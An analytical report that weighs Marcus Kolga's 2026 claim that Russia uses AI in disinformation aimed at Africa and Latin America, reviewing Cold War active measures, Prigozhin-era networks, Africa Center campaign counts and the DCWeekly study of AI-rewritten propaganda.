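# Marcus Kolga's November 2026 warning on Russia's use of AI for disinformation in Africa and Latin America

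## What Kolga said in November 2026

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The two often go together, but an embassy that publishes a lie under its own name is spreading disinformation openly, and a network of fake local accounts can run an influence operation using only true material. Moscow has used both abroad since Soviet times. Generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, is a new tool for both.

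Marcus Kolga, a Canadian researcher who has tracked Russian disinformation since 2007, discussed Russia's use of AI in an interview that Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, published on 24 November 2026. He said Russia increasingly uses AI to adapt its propaganda to different audiences and overcome language barriers. He singled out the Global South, particularly Africa and Latin America. The term also loosely covers much of Asia.

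### The interview

Ukrinform's *Маркус Колга, експерт із протидії дезінформації* ("Marcus Kolga, expert on countering disinformation") is mostly about Canadian politics and what the Canadian government should do. The headline is that Russian propaganda in Canada aims above all to weaken support for Ukraine. Kolga discusses Africa and Latin America in two sentences, at the end of an answer about how Russian strategy has changed.

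The interviewer had suggested that Russian propaganda, though old, grew much stronger after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kolga partly corrected this, saying that one of the sharpest escalations came in 2014, after Russia occupied Crimea, and that the operations became even more active in 2022. He considered the messages familiar. Russia justified the invasion by claiming that Nazis, including President Volodymyr Zelensky, ran Ukraine, and Moscow had also called its critics Nazis during the Cold War. He said the way such messages are spread has changed a good deal in recent years.

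Kolga said Russia increasingly uses AI and other technologies to adapt propaganda to different audiences. He said it pays particular attention to the Global South, especially Africa and Latin America, where AI "helps overcome language barriers and expand its information presence."

Kolga's statement is fairly cautious. He mentioned AI alongside other technologies, which he did not name, and said it "helps" with languages, which leaves plenty of room for human translators and local writers. He spoke of presence but did not claim that anyone in either region had changed their mind. He named no country, campaign or AI model in the passage and gave no figures. He was more specific about the West, citing Russian documents from the FBI's court filings on Doppelganger, a campaign built on cloned news sites, and describing a meme about Canada's prime minister.

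On 25 November Ukrinform turned the passage into a separate news item, *ШІ допомагає Росії розширювати географію дезінформаційних кампаній* (2026) ("AI helps Russia expand the geography of its disinformation campaigns"). The item quotes both sentences in full but frames them differently. A wider "geography" suggests new countries, while Kolga's wider "presence" could equally mean more material in countries where Russia was already active. The item also leaves out 2014, stating that Russia has run such campaigns for a long time and that they intensified in 2022.

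The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA reposted the item a few hours later as *ШІ допомагає Росії розширювати географію дезінформаційних кампаній* (2026). The only concrete examples from Kolga in the full text are Canadian. An English-language story, Mukhina's *Russia uses memes to hit Canadians where it hurts after brutal wildfires* (2026), followed on 27 November and led with the memes. In late November the claim could be found on more than one site, but all of them drew on the same conversation.

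The news item ends by recalling a statement made the previous week by the intelligence directorate of Ukraine's defence ministry (ГУР in Ukrainian). According to Ukrinform's *ГУР*, the directorate said on 19 November that generative AI was one of the key instruments of Russian intelligence services in operations meant to divide European Union societies. InternetUA's *ГУР* (2026) reports the directorate as saying that Russians were flooding social networks in Central Europe with AI-generated videos about elections. The videos carried the logos of respected news outlets, and synthetic presenters read out lies about European politicians. Other material accused politicians of crimes or attributed invented statements to them, and some called for Germany to split into two states again.

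That statement supports the general idea that Russia uses generative AI abroad, though it comes from a party to the war. Because it concerns Europe and mostly video, it has little bearing on whether Russian operators use AI to write for readers in Mali or Peru.

### Who Kolga is

Kolga's parents fled the Soviet occupation of Estonia in 1944 and settled in Canada. He described this history and how he came to work on disinformation in an earlier interview, Ukrinform's *Marcus Kolga, Canadian expert on disinformation* (2025). He became a journalist and in 2004 made a documentary about his grandfather's time in the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. He began actively tracking disinformation in 2007, when riots broke out in Estonia over the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial. He believes Russia orchestrated the riots. In 2020 he founded DisinfoWatch, a platform that documents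 foreign influence operations against Canadians. He is also a senior fellow at the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank in Ottawa.

AI, Africa and Latin America do not come up in the 2025 interview, which ran fourteen months before the November 2026 one under almost the same headline. When asked in 2025 how Russian disinformation reached Canadians, Kolga listed the Russian embassy and consulates, the state outlets RT and Sputnik, several sympathetic websites, and influencers whom RT had secretly paid. He was asked different questions in the two interviews, which may explain some of the difference, but AI was evidently not the first thing he thought of in 2025.

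Kolga's platform, DisinfoWatch, typically checks published statements against facts and scores them. One entry covers a claim about Western aid to Ukraine carried by TASS, a Russian state news agency. In response, DisinfoWatch cited the reviews that the International Monetary Fund completed in 2025 and Ukraine's financing gap of about $136.5 billion for 2026–2029. It scored the delivery of the claim at three out of four because a state outlet was openly quoting a state official. This method suits open propaganda, but finding out whether a hidden network in another region used a language model takes different evidence, such as account records or internal documents. DisinfoWatch also covers countries other than Russia, and in 2025 it published on an alleged American influence operation in Greenland.

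Russia and China have both sanctioned Kolga over his work, according to his interviewer. The Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* ran stories about him in 2019 and, he says, launched a petition to have his citizenship revoked. He says he is among the Canadians who have faced threats and harassment. These reactions show that his work annoys Moscow and Beijing, but not whether any particular statement of his is right or wrong.

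He is also openly an advocate. In Ukrinform's *Канаді слід активніше висилати російських дипломатів* (2026) ("Canada should expel Russian diplomats more actively"), another item from the November interview, he urges Ottawa to identify and expel embassy staff who spread propaganda, and he expects technology to bring further escalation. Some of his public statements are less careful than a researcher's should be. In 2025 he put Russian spending on disinformation at $1.3 billion a year without giving a source. In the same answer he advised Canadians who see content critical of Ukraine to ask who benefits, and said the answer is almost always Russia. That is a poor test, because a Canadian who objects to the cost of military aid may benefit Russia without having any connection to it. Kolga was more careful in November 2026, when he said that Russia fuses legitimate grievances with false stories.

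Kolga's long record lends weight to what he says about Russian messages in Canada. He told Ukrinform that he has regularly come across the "Nazi state" story about Ukraine since 2014, and that most Canadians recognise it as disinformation, which an alarmist would be unlikely to concede (*Російська пропаганда в Канаді поширює наративи про «нацистську Україну» та корупцію*, 2026). His record lends much less weight to his claims about Africa and Latin America. Ukrinform also belongs to a state at war with Russia, so it has a strong motive to publish warnings about Russian propaganda. The AI passage may still be true, but its claims need to be checked against evidence from other sources.

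### Four claims to check

The statement contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Russian influence activity has grown since 2022. To test this, researchers need counts from before and after that year that they made in the same way. A rise in published reports may only mean that more people are looking. The baseline matters too, because Kolga himself puts an earlier jump in 2014.

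2. Russia focuses on Africa and Latin America. This is a comparison, although it does not sound like one. A campaign in one African country shows that Russia is active there, while a focus ought to show up in money, staff or output relative to Europe and North America. Kolga's sentence is also ambiguous, since the "particular attention" could describe Russian propaganda as a whole or only its use of AI.

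3. Russian operators use AI to cross language barriers. One can ask whether they do so, and also whether the results are any good. The tool in question is usually a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can write, translate and rewrite, like those behind ChatGPT. Such models handle Spanish, Portuguese and French well, and these languages reach a large part of both regions. Bambara, spoken in Mali, and Quechua, spoken in the Andes, are harder cases. They are low-resource languages, with little digital text to train AI on.

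4. Russian operators use AI to fit messages to audiences. This may mean localisation, which is fitting a message to the language, issues and media of a country or group. It may also mean microtargeting, which is fitting it to the traits of an individual reader. Kolga's phrase, "different audiences", covers both. They call for different data and different skills, and proof of the first would not establish the second.

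### How investigators tie an operation to a state

All four claims are about "Russia", which covers embassies, state broadcasters, private contractors and front organisations, meaning news sites, institutes or charities that look independent but that an operation secretly runs. The source of an embassy's post is known, but claims about hidden campaigns depend on attribution, the evidence and reasoning that investigators use to tie an operation to a person, an organisation or a state.

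A 2022 Carnegie Endowment collection of essays for investigators includes a good example from Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. In August 2019, Twitter released 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that it had linked to the Chinese government. Wallis and two colleagues studied how the accounts had behaved over time. Many had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment in several languages before switching, in coordination, to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The accounts gave locations all over the world, but their posting times matched office hours in Beijing. Twitter, using information outsiders did not have, reported that some of the accounts had connected from unblocked addresses in mainland China, where the government blocks Twitter for ordinary people. The team hypothesized that a proxy acting for the Chinese government had bought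 old spam accounts on the market for hired influence.

The case rests on several clues combined, because none would have been enough alone. Singapore, Manila and Perth share Beijing's time zone, for example, and anyone can buy spam accounts. The most telling evidence came from the platform. Even then, the team could only hypothesize that the operator in China was a proxy for the government. A Russian campaign raises the same difficulty, because evidence may lead to a contractor in St Petersburg but not to the official who paid for the work.

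Dean Jackson and Victoria Smith, who introduce the Carnegie collection, warn that mistaken attribution may lead platforms to censor real people whom investigators have wrongly linked to an operation, and governments to impose sanctions on the wrong state. A false accusation before an election could also shift the debate or damage trust in the result. In the same collection, Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen list common faults in the field, including relying on an authority's opinion instead of evidence that others can verify, and trusting a single source too much. Anyone who cites Kolga's two sentences as proof of what Russia does in Africa makes both mistakes.

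### The Breakout Scale

Identifying who ran an operation doesn't show how far it spread. One forged video may end up on the evening news even when thousands of other posts reach almost nobody. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis company Graphika, proposed a common measure of spread. He wanted investigators to be able to apply it while an operation was still under way, using only what they can observe and others can verify. They first check whether the content has stayed on one platform and within one community of users, then look for particular kinds of amplification outside social media. The table uses an invented example, a false story that a foreign company has poisoned a river.

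| Category | What investigators observe | The invented example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content spreads in one community on one platform | One party's supporters share the story in their Facebook groups |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The same supporters also pass it around on Telegram |
| Three | It spreads on several platforms and reaches several communities | Supporters of rival parties share it on both |
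| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A national newspaper prints it as news |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A presidential candidate repeats it in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | The government suspends the company's licence |

A call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if hardly anyone has seen it, so that rating does not always mean wide reach.

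Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people an operation targets. This makes the scale much easier to use, but it is also its main limit. A Category Four rating means that the press picked up a story, but analysts need surveys or experiments to find out whether readers believed it.

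*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but fits poorly with those that don't seek wide exposure. Its example is an influence-for-hire service, reported by the AI company Anthropic in April 2025, that used invented personas to promote political messages for paying clients. Anthropic concluded that investigators also need ways to assess operations that build relationships and become part of communities. The objection applies to Kolga's fourth claim, because an operation that used AI to write persuasively for one small group could achieve its sponsors' aims without ever rising above Category One.

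## Russian campaigns in Africa and Latin America before and after the 2022 invasion

Kolga's first claim, that Russian operations intensified after 2022, is probably right for Africa, though the build-up there began around 2018. Nobody seems to have counted campaigns in Latin America before and after the invasion, so the claim for that region rests on individual cases and official statements. Soviet-bloc intelligence services were already using the same basic method in the 1960s, when they worked through local writers and newspapers.

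### Planted stories in the Cold War

The KGB, the Soviet security service, used the term "active measures" for secret operations meant to turn foreign opinion against the West, mostly through the press. In Latin America it relied heavily on the StB, the intelligence service of communist Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia had a wider network of diplomatic missions there than the Soviet Union did, and in the early 1960s StB officers worked in nine Latin American countries under KGB supervision.

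The StB's main outlet in Uruguay was *Época*, a left-wing daily in Montevideo. Many small shareholders owned the paper, which was supposed to keep it independent but left it permanently short of money. In June 1964 the StB recruited Vivian Trías, a socialist politician with close ties to *Época*, and in May 1965 it recruited the paper's chairman, the economist Guillermo Bernhard. The StB's first operation in *Época* aimed to intensify existing anger across Latin America over events in Panama, where in January 1964 the US authorities had violently put down crowds demanding that the Panamanian flag fly in the Canal Zone.

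Usually, a local contributor placed the material in a newspaper, and other outlets then copied it. The Soviet news agency picked up items from provincial papers in developing countries and carried them around the world, so a story could spread widely even if few people read the first paper. The StB's rules called for such stories to contain some truth that a reader could check.

Officers also chose the medium to suit the audience, favouring newspapers in the more literate countries of Latin America, and radio or letters to selected addresses in African countries where few people could read. The CIA's *Psywar By Forgery* found that the bloc planted many forged documents in small "independent" newspapers that it subsidised or controlled. In Guinea in 1965, Czechoslovak officers staged an incident to prepare the ground for a forged letter, according to the Czech Security Services Archive's *Disinformation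 in Guinea*. The CIA ran its own press operations in Latin America from the 1950s.

Historians often cannot tell which of *Época*'s anti-American articles came from Prague. Officials destroyed almost all the files on active measures after communism fell in late 1989, and the paper's editors also published plenty of such articles on their own initiative. Investigators now have the same trouble telling which material comes from Moscow when editors and influencers already agree with it.

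The best-documented campaign to reach Africa was about AIDS and started in India. On 17 July 1983, *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that served as a KGB front, printed a front-page letter from an anonymous American "scientist and anthropologist". It claimed that Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, a US Army site in Maryland, had produced the disease. The letter did not get the reaction the KGB wanted, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), and the next attempt came two years later.

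The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* reconstructs that second attempt from Bulgarian archives. In a telegram of 7 September 1985, the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the story. It cited as support "facts" in the press of developing countries, "in particular India", where the KGB itself had planted the story.

In 1986, delegates to the Non-Aligned Movement's summit in Harare, Zimbabwe, could pick up a version prepared for African readers, a brochure titled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". It contained a study by the East German biologist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli, and its title played on resentment at the idea that the epidemic had started in Africa. East German intelligence apparently helped to copy and distribute it. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that Segal's writings had "gained considerable resonance in African countries", but it was describing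 its own success and gave no measurement.

Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role in 1992, but the story kept circulating. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, Russian outlets claimed that the United States, Britain and apartheid South Africa had engineered the virus to kill black Africans. In February 2018, Sputnik's French service cited Segal's thesis again.

### State media and Prigozhin's networks, 2014 to 2021

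By 2018 Russia could reach Spanish and French readers through its own outlets, without relying on friendly newspapers. RT launched its Spanish service in 2009, with correspondents in Latin America (CiberCuba, *Russia trains influencers to spread disinformation about Cuba, according to a report*, 2026). Sputnik, which Moscow launched in 2014, added Spanish, Portuguese and French services, and RT opened a French channel in 2017. A columnist in The Washington Times (2025) put RT's Spanish-speaking staff in Moscow at more than 200. The column is a polemic against RT, but a full foreign-language news service would be expected to have a large staff.

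More than 600 African news websites had also picked up RT and Sputnik content "as normal sources", according to *Documented Disinformation Campaigns in Africa* (2022) by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an academic institution within the US Department of Defense. Readers of those sites might not know that a story came from Russian state media.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman, ran most of the hidden campaigns of this period. He financed the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose fake accounts had targeted American voters in 2016, and led the Wagner Group, a mercenary force. He ran disinformation campaigns in every African country where Wagner operated, according to the Africa Center's *Mapping Disinformation in Africa* (2022). The two businesses supported each other, since an isolated government could get soldiers and favourable publicity from the same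 supplier. Mark Duerksen, a researcher at the Africa Center, calls this combination "a whole toolkit" in *Russia's Influence Machine* (2024), an article in the US military magazine ADF.

In 2018 Prigozhin's companies began running pages aimed at seven countries, from Côte d'Ivoire to Mozambique. They used the pages to support ruling-party candidates, attack France and promote Russian mining and arms deals. The pages' 48,000 posts drew more than 9.7 million interactions. In 2019 entities linked to Prigozhin planned to help the African National Congress in South Africa's election by discrediting its two main rivals. The Africa Center lists the effect as uncertain.

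From 2020, a group of Facebook pages posing as charities and community groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, published posts backing the military and attacking France. Before Mali's coup that year, a third of their posts appeared within 60 seconds of another post in the group, which suggests central control. The German broadcaster DW also dates the intensification of Russian campaigns in the Sahel to 2020, shortly before Wagner arrived in Mali and well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

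### Paying people who spoke the language

Prigozhin's organisation overcame language barriers by hiring local people. It ran some accounts from abroad and paid locals to run others, where they posted content supplied by a central source. The Africa Center calls this a "franchise" system. In Sudan the organisation hired Sudanese citizens to run pages that posed as politicians or news outlets, and the network gained more than 440,000 followers. Wagner affiliates hired Libyans to produce material about the war in Libya.

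Besides handling the language, a Sudanese page manager knew which politicians mattered in a given week and how people joked about them. Using local staff also made the pages harder for Facebook to detect, because the accounts belonged to real people in the targeted country.

Another method was to pay people who already had an audience. From 2019, starting with the Russia–Africa summit in Sochi, entities tied to Prigozhin recruited, instructed and financed African influencers, intellectuals and media figures. These people repeated Russian messages on social media, in the publications of Russian-backed think tanks, and on stations such as Afrique Média TV and Radio Lengo Songo. DW reports that Russian agents allegedly founded Lengo Songo in 2018 in Bangui, capital of the Central African Republic. Radio made sense there by the same reasoning the StB's officers had used in the 1960s. Only about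 7 percent of the country's population used the internet in January 2022, according to *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond* (2023), a report by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team.

The best-known case of local hiring, a troll operation in Ghana, targeted readers in the United States rather than Africa. In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed accounts run from an office near Accra that presented itself as a human rights charity. Facebook said Ghanaians and Nigerians had run the accounts for people in Russia, and linked the operation to the Internet Research Agency. The staff wrote in English, largely about racism and police violence. The case shows how Russian operators hired fluent English speakers where wages were low. It doesn't show that Russia focused on African audiences, although people often cite it in that context.

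Paid staff can also talk about their work. CNN interviewed employees of the Ghanaian office, some of whom said they hadn't known they were working for Russians. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist whom Russians had paid to spread disinformation, later described how networks linked to Wagner had got into the local media, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Replacing staff with a language model would save an operator wages and remove some potential witnesses, but it would not supply a trusted local voice or a radio frequency, which were a large part of what the Russians were paying for.

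Hiring has not solved Russia's language problem. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) still lists language barriers among the obstacles to Russian educational and cultural propaganda in Africa, along with scarce resources and Africans' limited familiarity with Russian culture.

### The turn away from Europe

In early March 2022 the European Union suspended RT and Sputnik broadcasts in its member states, including RT's French and Spanish channels. Neither Africa nor Latin America had a comparable ban, so the French and Spanish services could keep serving their audiences there. Before the invasion RT had registered at least four new African domain names, and it planned an editorial office in Nairobi. The bans probably sped up an expansion into Africa that had already begun.

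Two covert campaigns followed almost at once. On 2 March, thousands of new, fake and hacked accounts began pushing the hashtags #IstandwithPutin and #IstandwithRussia, with South Africa, Ghana and Nigeria among the targets. At about the same time, hackers broke into accounts on Buffer, a tool for scheduling social media posts, and used 618 of them to publish 766 pro-Russian messages. Some of the accounts belonged to Nigerian journalists. The Africa Center lists the perpetrator of both campaigns as undetermined, so neither has been firmly tied to Moscow.

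The largest burst of activity came with the coup in Niger in July 2023. Prigozhin welcomed it on Telegram while it was still under way. In the following month, content about Niger rose by 6,645 percent on 45 Telegram channels belonging to the Russian state and Wagner, according to the Africa Center's *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024). Related networks claimed that West African states were about to invade and that French fighter jets were landing in Senegal. These false reports are better evidence of a campaign than the percentage alone, because any news service would write far more about a country after a coup.

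When Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, Wagner had direct links to about half of the Russian campaigns documented in Africa. The Russian state then began to take over what he had built. One part carried on as Politology, a network that Russia's foreign intelligence service oversees, according to FDD's *How Russia Used Influence Operations To Undermine U.S. Interests in Africa* (2026). Other operations passed to the new Africa Corps, a military force, and to African Initiative, a news agency.

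African Initiative presents itself as an ordinary news agency covering Africa. The Africa Center links it to Russian intelligence and says that Artem Kureyev oversees it from Moscow. In February 2024 the US State Department accused it of planning a campaign against Western-funded health projects, beginning with false claims about an outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease. If the accusation is correct, the plan reused the theme of the Harare brochure. The EU sanctioned the agency and Kureyev in December 2024.

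Russia also works openly with local media. The National Endowment for Democracy (2026), a foundation funded by the US Congress, reports that Russian state outlets have around 60 bureaus worldwide, which use content-sharing partnerships to place stories in local and regional media across the Global South. In Egypt, state-run outlets regularly republish Russian state material. Such partnerships give Moscow the editing, translation and distribution that the StB once got from *Época*, without the need for a secret agent.

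The State Department has described a covert version of the same arrangement in Latin America. CiberCuba cites the department's account of campaigns in at least 13 countries, in which firms such as the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, recruited local journalists and influencers. According to the department's November 2023 statement, the plan was for a team in Russia to write the material and send it to editorial staff in Latin America, who would revise it and get it into local media. Russian operators in both regions thus depended on people who could make a text from Moscow read like a local one, a task Kolga says AI now helps with.

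### Themes that suited both regions

Anti-colonialism was Russia's most effective message across both regions. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia targets the global majority and the Commonwealth of Independent States*, Russia presents its actions as a struggle against Western hegemony and seeks support from states that suffered colonial rule. In French-speaking West Africa, the main target was France. DFRLab found that anti-French and pro-Russian sentiment rose together as French troops left Mali in 2022, with Russia cast as the alternative to Western aid. In Latin America, the same argument works against the United States. Because the grievances are real in both regions, the message is hard to rebut by checking facts.

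In 2022, Russian officials made a more practical argument, blaming Western sanctions for the rising cost of grain and fertiliser. EU sanctions exempted food, and Russia's navy was blockading Ukrainian ports, but importing countries did face higher prices and banks hesitated to handle Russian payments.

The claim that Nazis run Ukraine, which Kolga stressed, depends more on memories of the Second World War. Russian diplomats still try to pass on those memories. In the second quarter of 2026, the Russian embassy in Venezuela gave a university lecture in Caracas that used both the "Great Patriotic War" and the killings in Bucha as case studies in information warfare, according to ATAFIMI's *Welcome, Péter Magyar* (2026), a monitoring report by fact-checkers in ten countries.

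Brookings' *Russian disinformation in Africa* drew on more than 85 million tweets about Russia and Ukraine from February to August 2022, and found that many of the themes Russia repeated did not dominate African users' conversation.

### What the African counts measure

The most quoted evidence of growth comes from two counts by the Africa Center, published on 26 April 2022, two months after the invasion, and on 13 March 2024. The second draws on the work of more than 30 African researchers and organisations and covers 39 countries. It includes 80 Russian campaigns, which targeted more than 22 of those countries.

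| Documented campaigns in Africa | April 2022 | March 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | at least 16 | 80 | about 5 times |
| All others | roughly 34 | 109 | about 3 times |
| Total | more than 50 | 189 | nearly 4 times |
| Russian share | about a third | 42% | |

The figures for "all others" and the shares are calculated from the Center's totals. The Center gives the Russian share in 2024 as "nearly 40 percent", which is slightly too low.

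Both counts are cumulative, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Russian activity rose sharply after the invasion. The 2024 total includes campaigns in the Central African Republic that go back to at least 2018, and 19 in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since the same year. Researchers documented 64 more Russian campaigns between the two counts, but some of these may have begun earlier and gone unnoticed.

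The totals also depend on what counts as one campaign. A list that the Center published with its first count has 23 rows, one of which covers Prigozhin's pages in all seven countries. At most nine rows name a Russian sponsor or describe pro-Russian content, but the Center's Russian total was 16, so it apparently counted some rows more than once. DFRLab read the same material as 23 campaigns, 16 of them Russian, which would make Russia's share 70 percent instead of about a third.

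The start years in the list fit Kolga's timeline poorly. Seven of the nine campaigns began before 2022. One, in Libya, dates from 2014, but it involved Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as Russia. The rest began in 2018 or later. The 2014 escalation Kolga described concerned Ukraine and the West, and the first clear jump in Africa came about four years later.

More searching could explain part of the rise. DFRLab had identified nine of the campaigns in the 2022 list, so one team's workload noticeably affected the total. Tessa Knight, one of its researchers, told the Africa Center that she had never investigated an online space in Africa without finding disinformation. If her experience is typical, more investigators would find more campaigns. For illustration, if 160 Russian campaigns had existed all along, researchers who had found a tenth of them by 2022 and half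 by 2024 would report 16 and then 80, with no change in Russian behaviour. DFRLab said in 2023 that it was unclear whether the increase came from more scrutiny, better analysis or more activity.

The difference between the first two rows of the table is some evidence of a real increase. If researchers had only searched more in general, the counts of Russian and other campaigns should have grown by about the same factor, but the Russian count grew faster. However, researchers and their funders had good reason after February 2022 to look for Russian campaigns in particular, and the coups in the Sahel drew them to the region where Russia was most active. The Center is also part of the Pentagon, which gives it another reason to watch Russia closely, though its 2022 list links to the underlying investigations, so anyone can check them.

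Ukrinform's *CCD* reports Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation as saying that Russia had sponsored about 80 campaigns against Western humanitarian missions in 22 countries since 2022. These figures almost certainly come from the Africa Center, but the campaigns it counted go back well before 2022 and cover elections, coups and mercenaries as well as aid.

### Evidence that depends less on searching

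Counts of openly published material avoid some of these problems, because researchers don't have to uncover the outlets first. After the invasion, RT Arabic published 30 to 35 percent more often on social media and Sputnik Arabic 80 percent more often, according to NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga. Russian embassies gained 41 percent more social media followers between February 2022 and March 2023 and also posted more. These are real increases in output, and Arabic-language services reach North Africa, but the figures cover open propaganda and provide little evidence about hidden networks south of the Sahara.

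*Shifting alliances in West Africa* (2025), from the EU Institute for Security Studies, measures Russian engagement with a country by counting media references to Russia. Between 2020 and 2023, this measure rose by 703 percent in Mali, 940 percent in Burkina Faso and 947 percent in Niger. Russia clearly became far more important in all three Sahel countries. But journalists also mention Russia when Wagner fighters arrive or a junta visits Moscow, so the figures mix propaganda with ordinary news about Russian policy. Each figure also covers the whole period from 2020 to 2023, so it doesn't separate growth before the 2022 invasion from growth after it.

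The African evidence as a whole suggests that Russian activity was already growing before 2022 and increased further afterwards. Nobody can reliably measure the increase, and a fivefold rise in documented campaigns is a poor estimate of it.

### Latin America, and the years since 2024

Latin America seems to have no equivalent of the Africa Center's counts. CiberCuba reports that Russian operations there intensified after February 2022, and the 13 countries identified by the State Department show that they were widespread, but neither source provides a baseline. Colombia One's *US Says Russia Trained 1,000+ Latin American Influencers to Spread Disinformation* reports an American claim that also lacks one, and attending a course doesn't make somebody an agent. The Fulcrum reports that RT en Español's director, Victoria Vorontsova, said during the channel's courses in Mexico that its audience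 "keeps growing", but she has an obvious interest in saying so.

There appears to be no newer count for Africa either. The Africa Center's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)* page lists work up to May 2026 but no successor to the March 2024 survey. In November 2026, YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) still used the old figures. Anyone who cites the 189 campaigns as evidence that Russian activity in Africa is rising now is relying on data more than two and a half years old.

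The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation worldwide in 2025 and attributed 29 percent to Russia. Côte d'Ivoire, with 13 incidents, was the only sub-Saharan country among the 15 most targeted, which included no Latin American countries. Ukraine had 112 incidents and France 107. EEAS also concluded that Russia had focused more on Europe that year.

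That ranking is only weak evidence against a Russian focus on the Global South. EEAS says it does not monitor all regions or languages, and it watches Europe most closely. About 88 percent of the content it recorded came from X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from other platforms. Campaigns aimed at African countries often use Facebook, where EEAS sees less, and its data would not include radio at all. EEAS expects Africa and Latin America to remain Russian priorities, citing Moscow's past funding of covert operations there.

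ATAFIMI's monitoring for April to June 2026 covers Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, and describes cases without giving totals. In the clearest case, Russia's foreign intelligence service issued a press release claiming that Kyiv was working with Mexican drug cartels. Russian news agencies circulated it, and Mexican outlets picked it up. Related messages drew more than 124,000 views. The intelligence service published the claim under its own name, whereas Soviet-bloc services had usually hidden the source of such stories.

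Activity appears to have fallen in Venezuela. Cazadores de Fake News, a Venezuelan fact-checking group, told ATAFIMI that the state teams which once turned geopolitical propaganda into viral campaigns remained "completely dismantled", leaving little more than press releases. Those teams worked for the Venezuelan government, so Russia lost a local amplifier that it did not control.

In Argentina, by contrast, ATAFIMI saw more stories that had previously circulated mainly in Europe, such as claims that Ukraine was attacking civilians. It thinks X may have contributed. In late April 2026 the platform began automatically translating posts with Grok, the AI system of X's sister company xAI, so a post written in Russian could now reach Argentines without its author translating it. AI helped propaganda cross a language barrier in this case, but the tool belonged to an American platform, and the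 increase may have required no extra work from Moscow.

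## The first uses of generative AI in Russian campaigns, 2023 to 2025

By late 2023 some Russian operators were using large language models for the kind of writing and translation that others had hired people to do. The earliest switch to AI that researchers have dated to the day was on 20 September 2023 at DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Over the next two years investigators found AI in campaigns aimed at Europe and North America, and then in French and Swahili material for Africa. The models involved are long out of date, so these cases show how the practice began but are a poor guide to what an operator can do in late 2026.

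### DCWeekly before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DCWeekly as part of a Russian operation. The site carried a lot of ordinary news and a few invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The network behind the site also spread its stories through media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt, but DCWeekly itself was aimed at American readers.

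The ordinary news probably served to make the site look real. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined how AI had changed the site's production in *Generative propaganda*. They collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts before the exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

The researchers dated the switch by the wording of the articles. They could trace every story published before 20 September to a handful of other sites, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American outlet. The operators had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. For articles published from that day on, searches for exact phrases found no matches, but many of the articles shared facts, quotations and pictures with stories that other outlets, now mostly Fox News and Russian state media, had published the same day.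 One article from the first day contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 model had generated it and that its views did not necessarily reflect those of Fox News.

After the switch to generative AI, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the fall as their baseline, which gives a more cautious figure. They also found a significant jump in weekly output at the date of the switch using a regression discontinuity analysis, although this kind of test is sensitive to a dip just before the date. They acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. Copying and pasting was already quick, so part of the gain probably came from automating other steps, such as choosing articles.

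The evidence on the range of topics is weaker. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, an increase of about 55 percent, which Wack and colleagues call almost double. The average also measures how mixed individual articles are rather than how many topics the site covers, so a site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0.

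A second test measured the site's focus. A language model scored how strongly each article supported a statement such as "The text mentions guns", with 1 as the highest score.

| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October would have increased coverage of violence on any news site, but the rise in DCWeekly's coverage of guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators wanted this change or it was a by-product of the new method. DCWeekly had changed its sources at the same time, and a site that rewrites Fox News articles will cover the subjects Fox News chooses.

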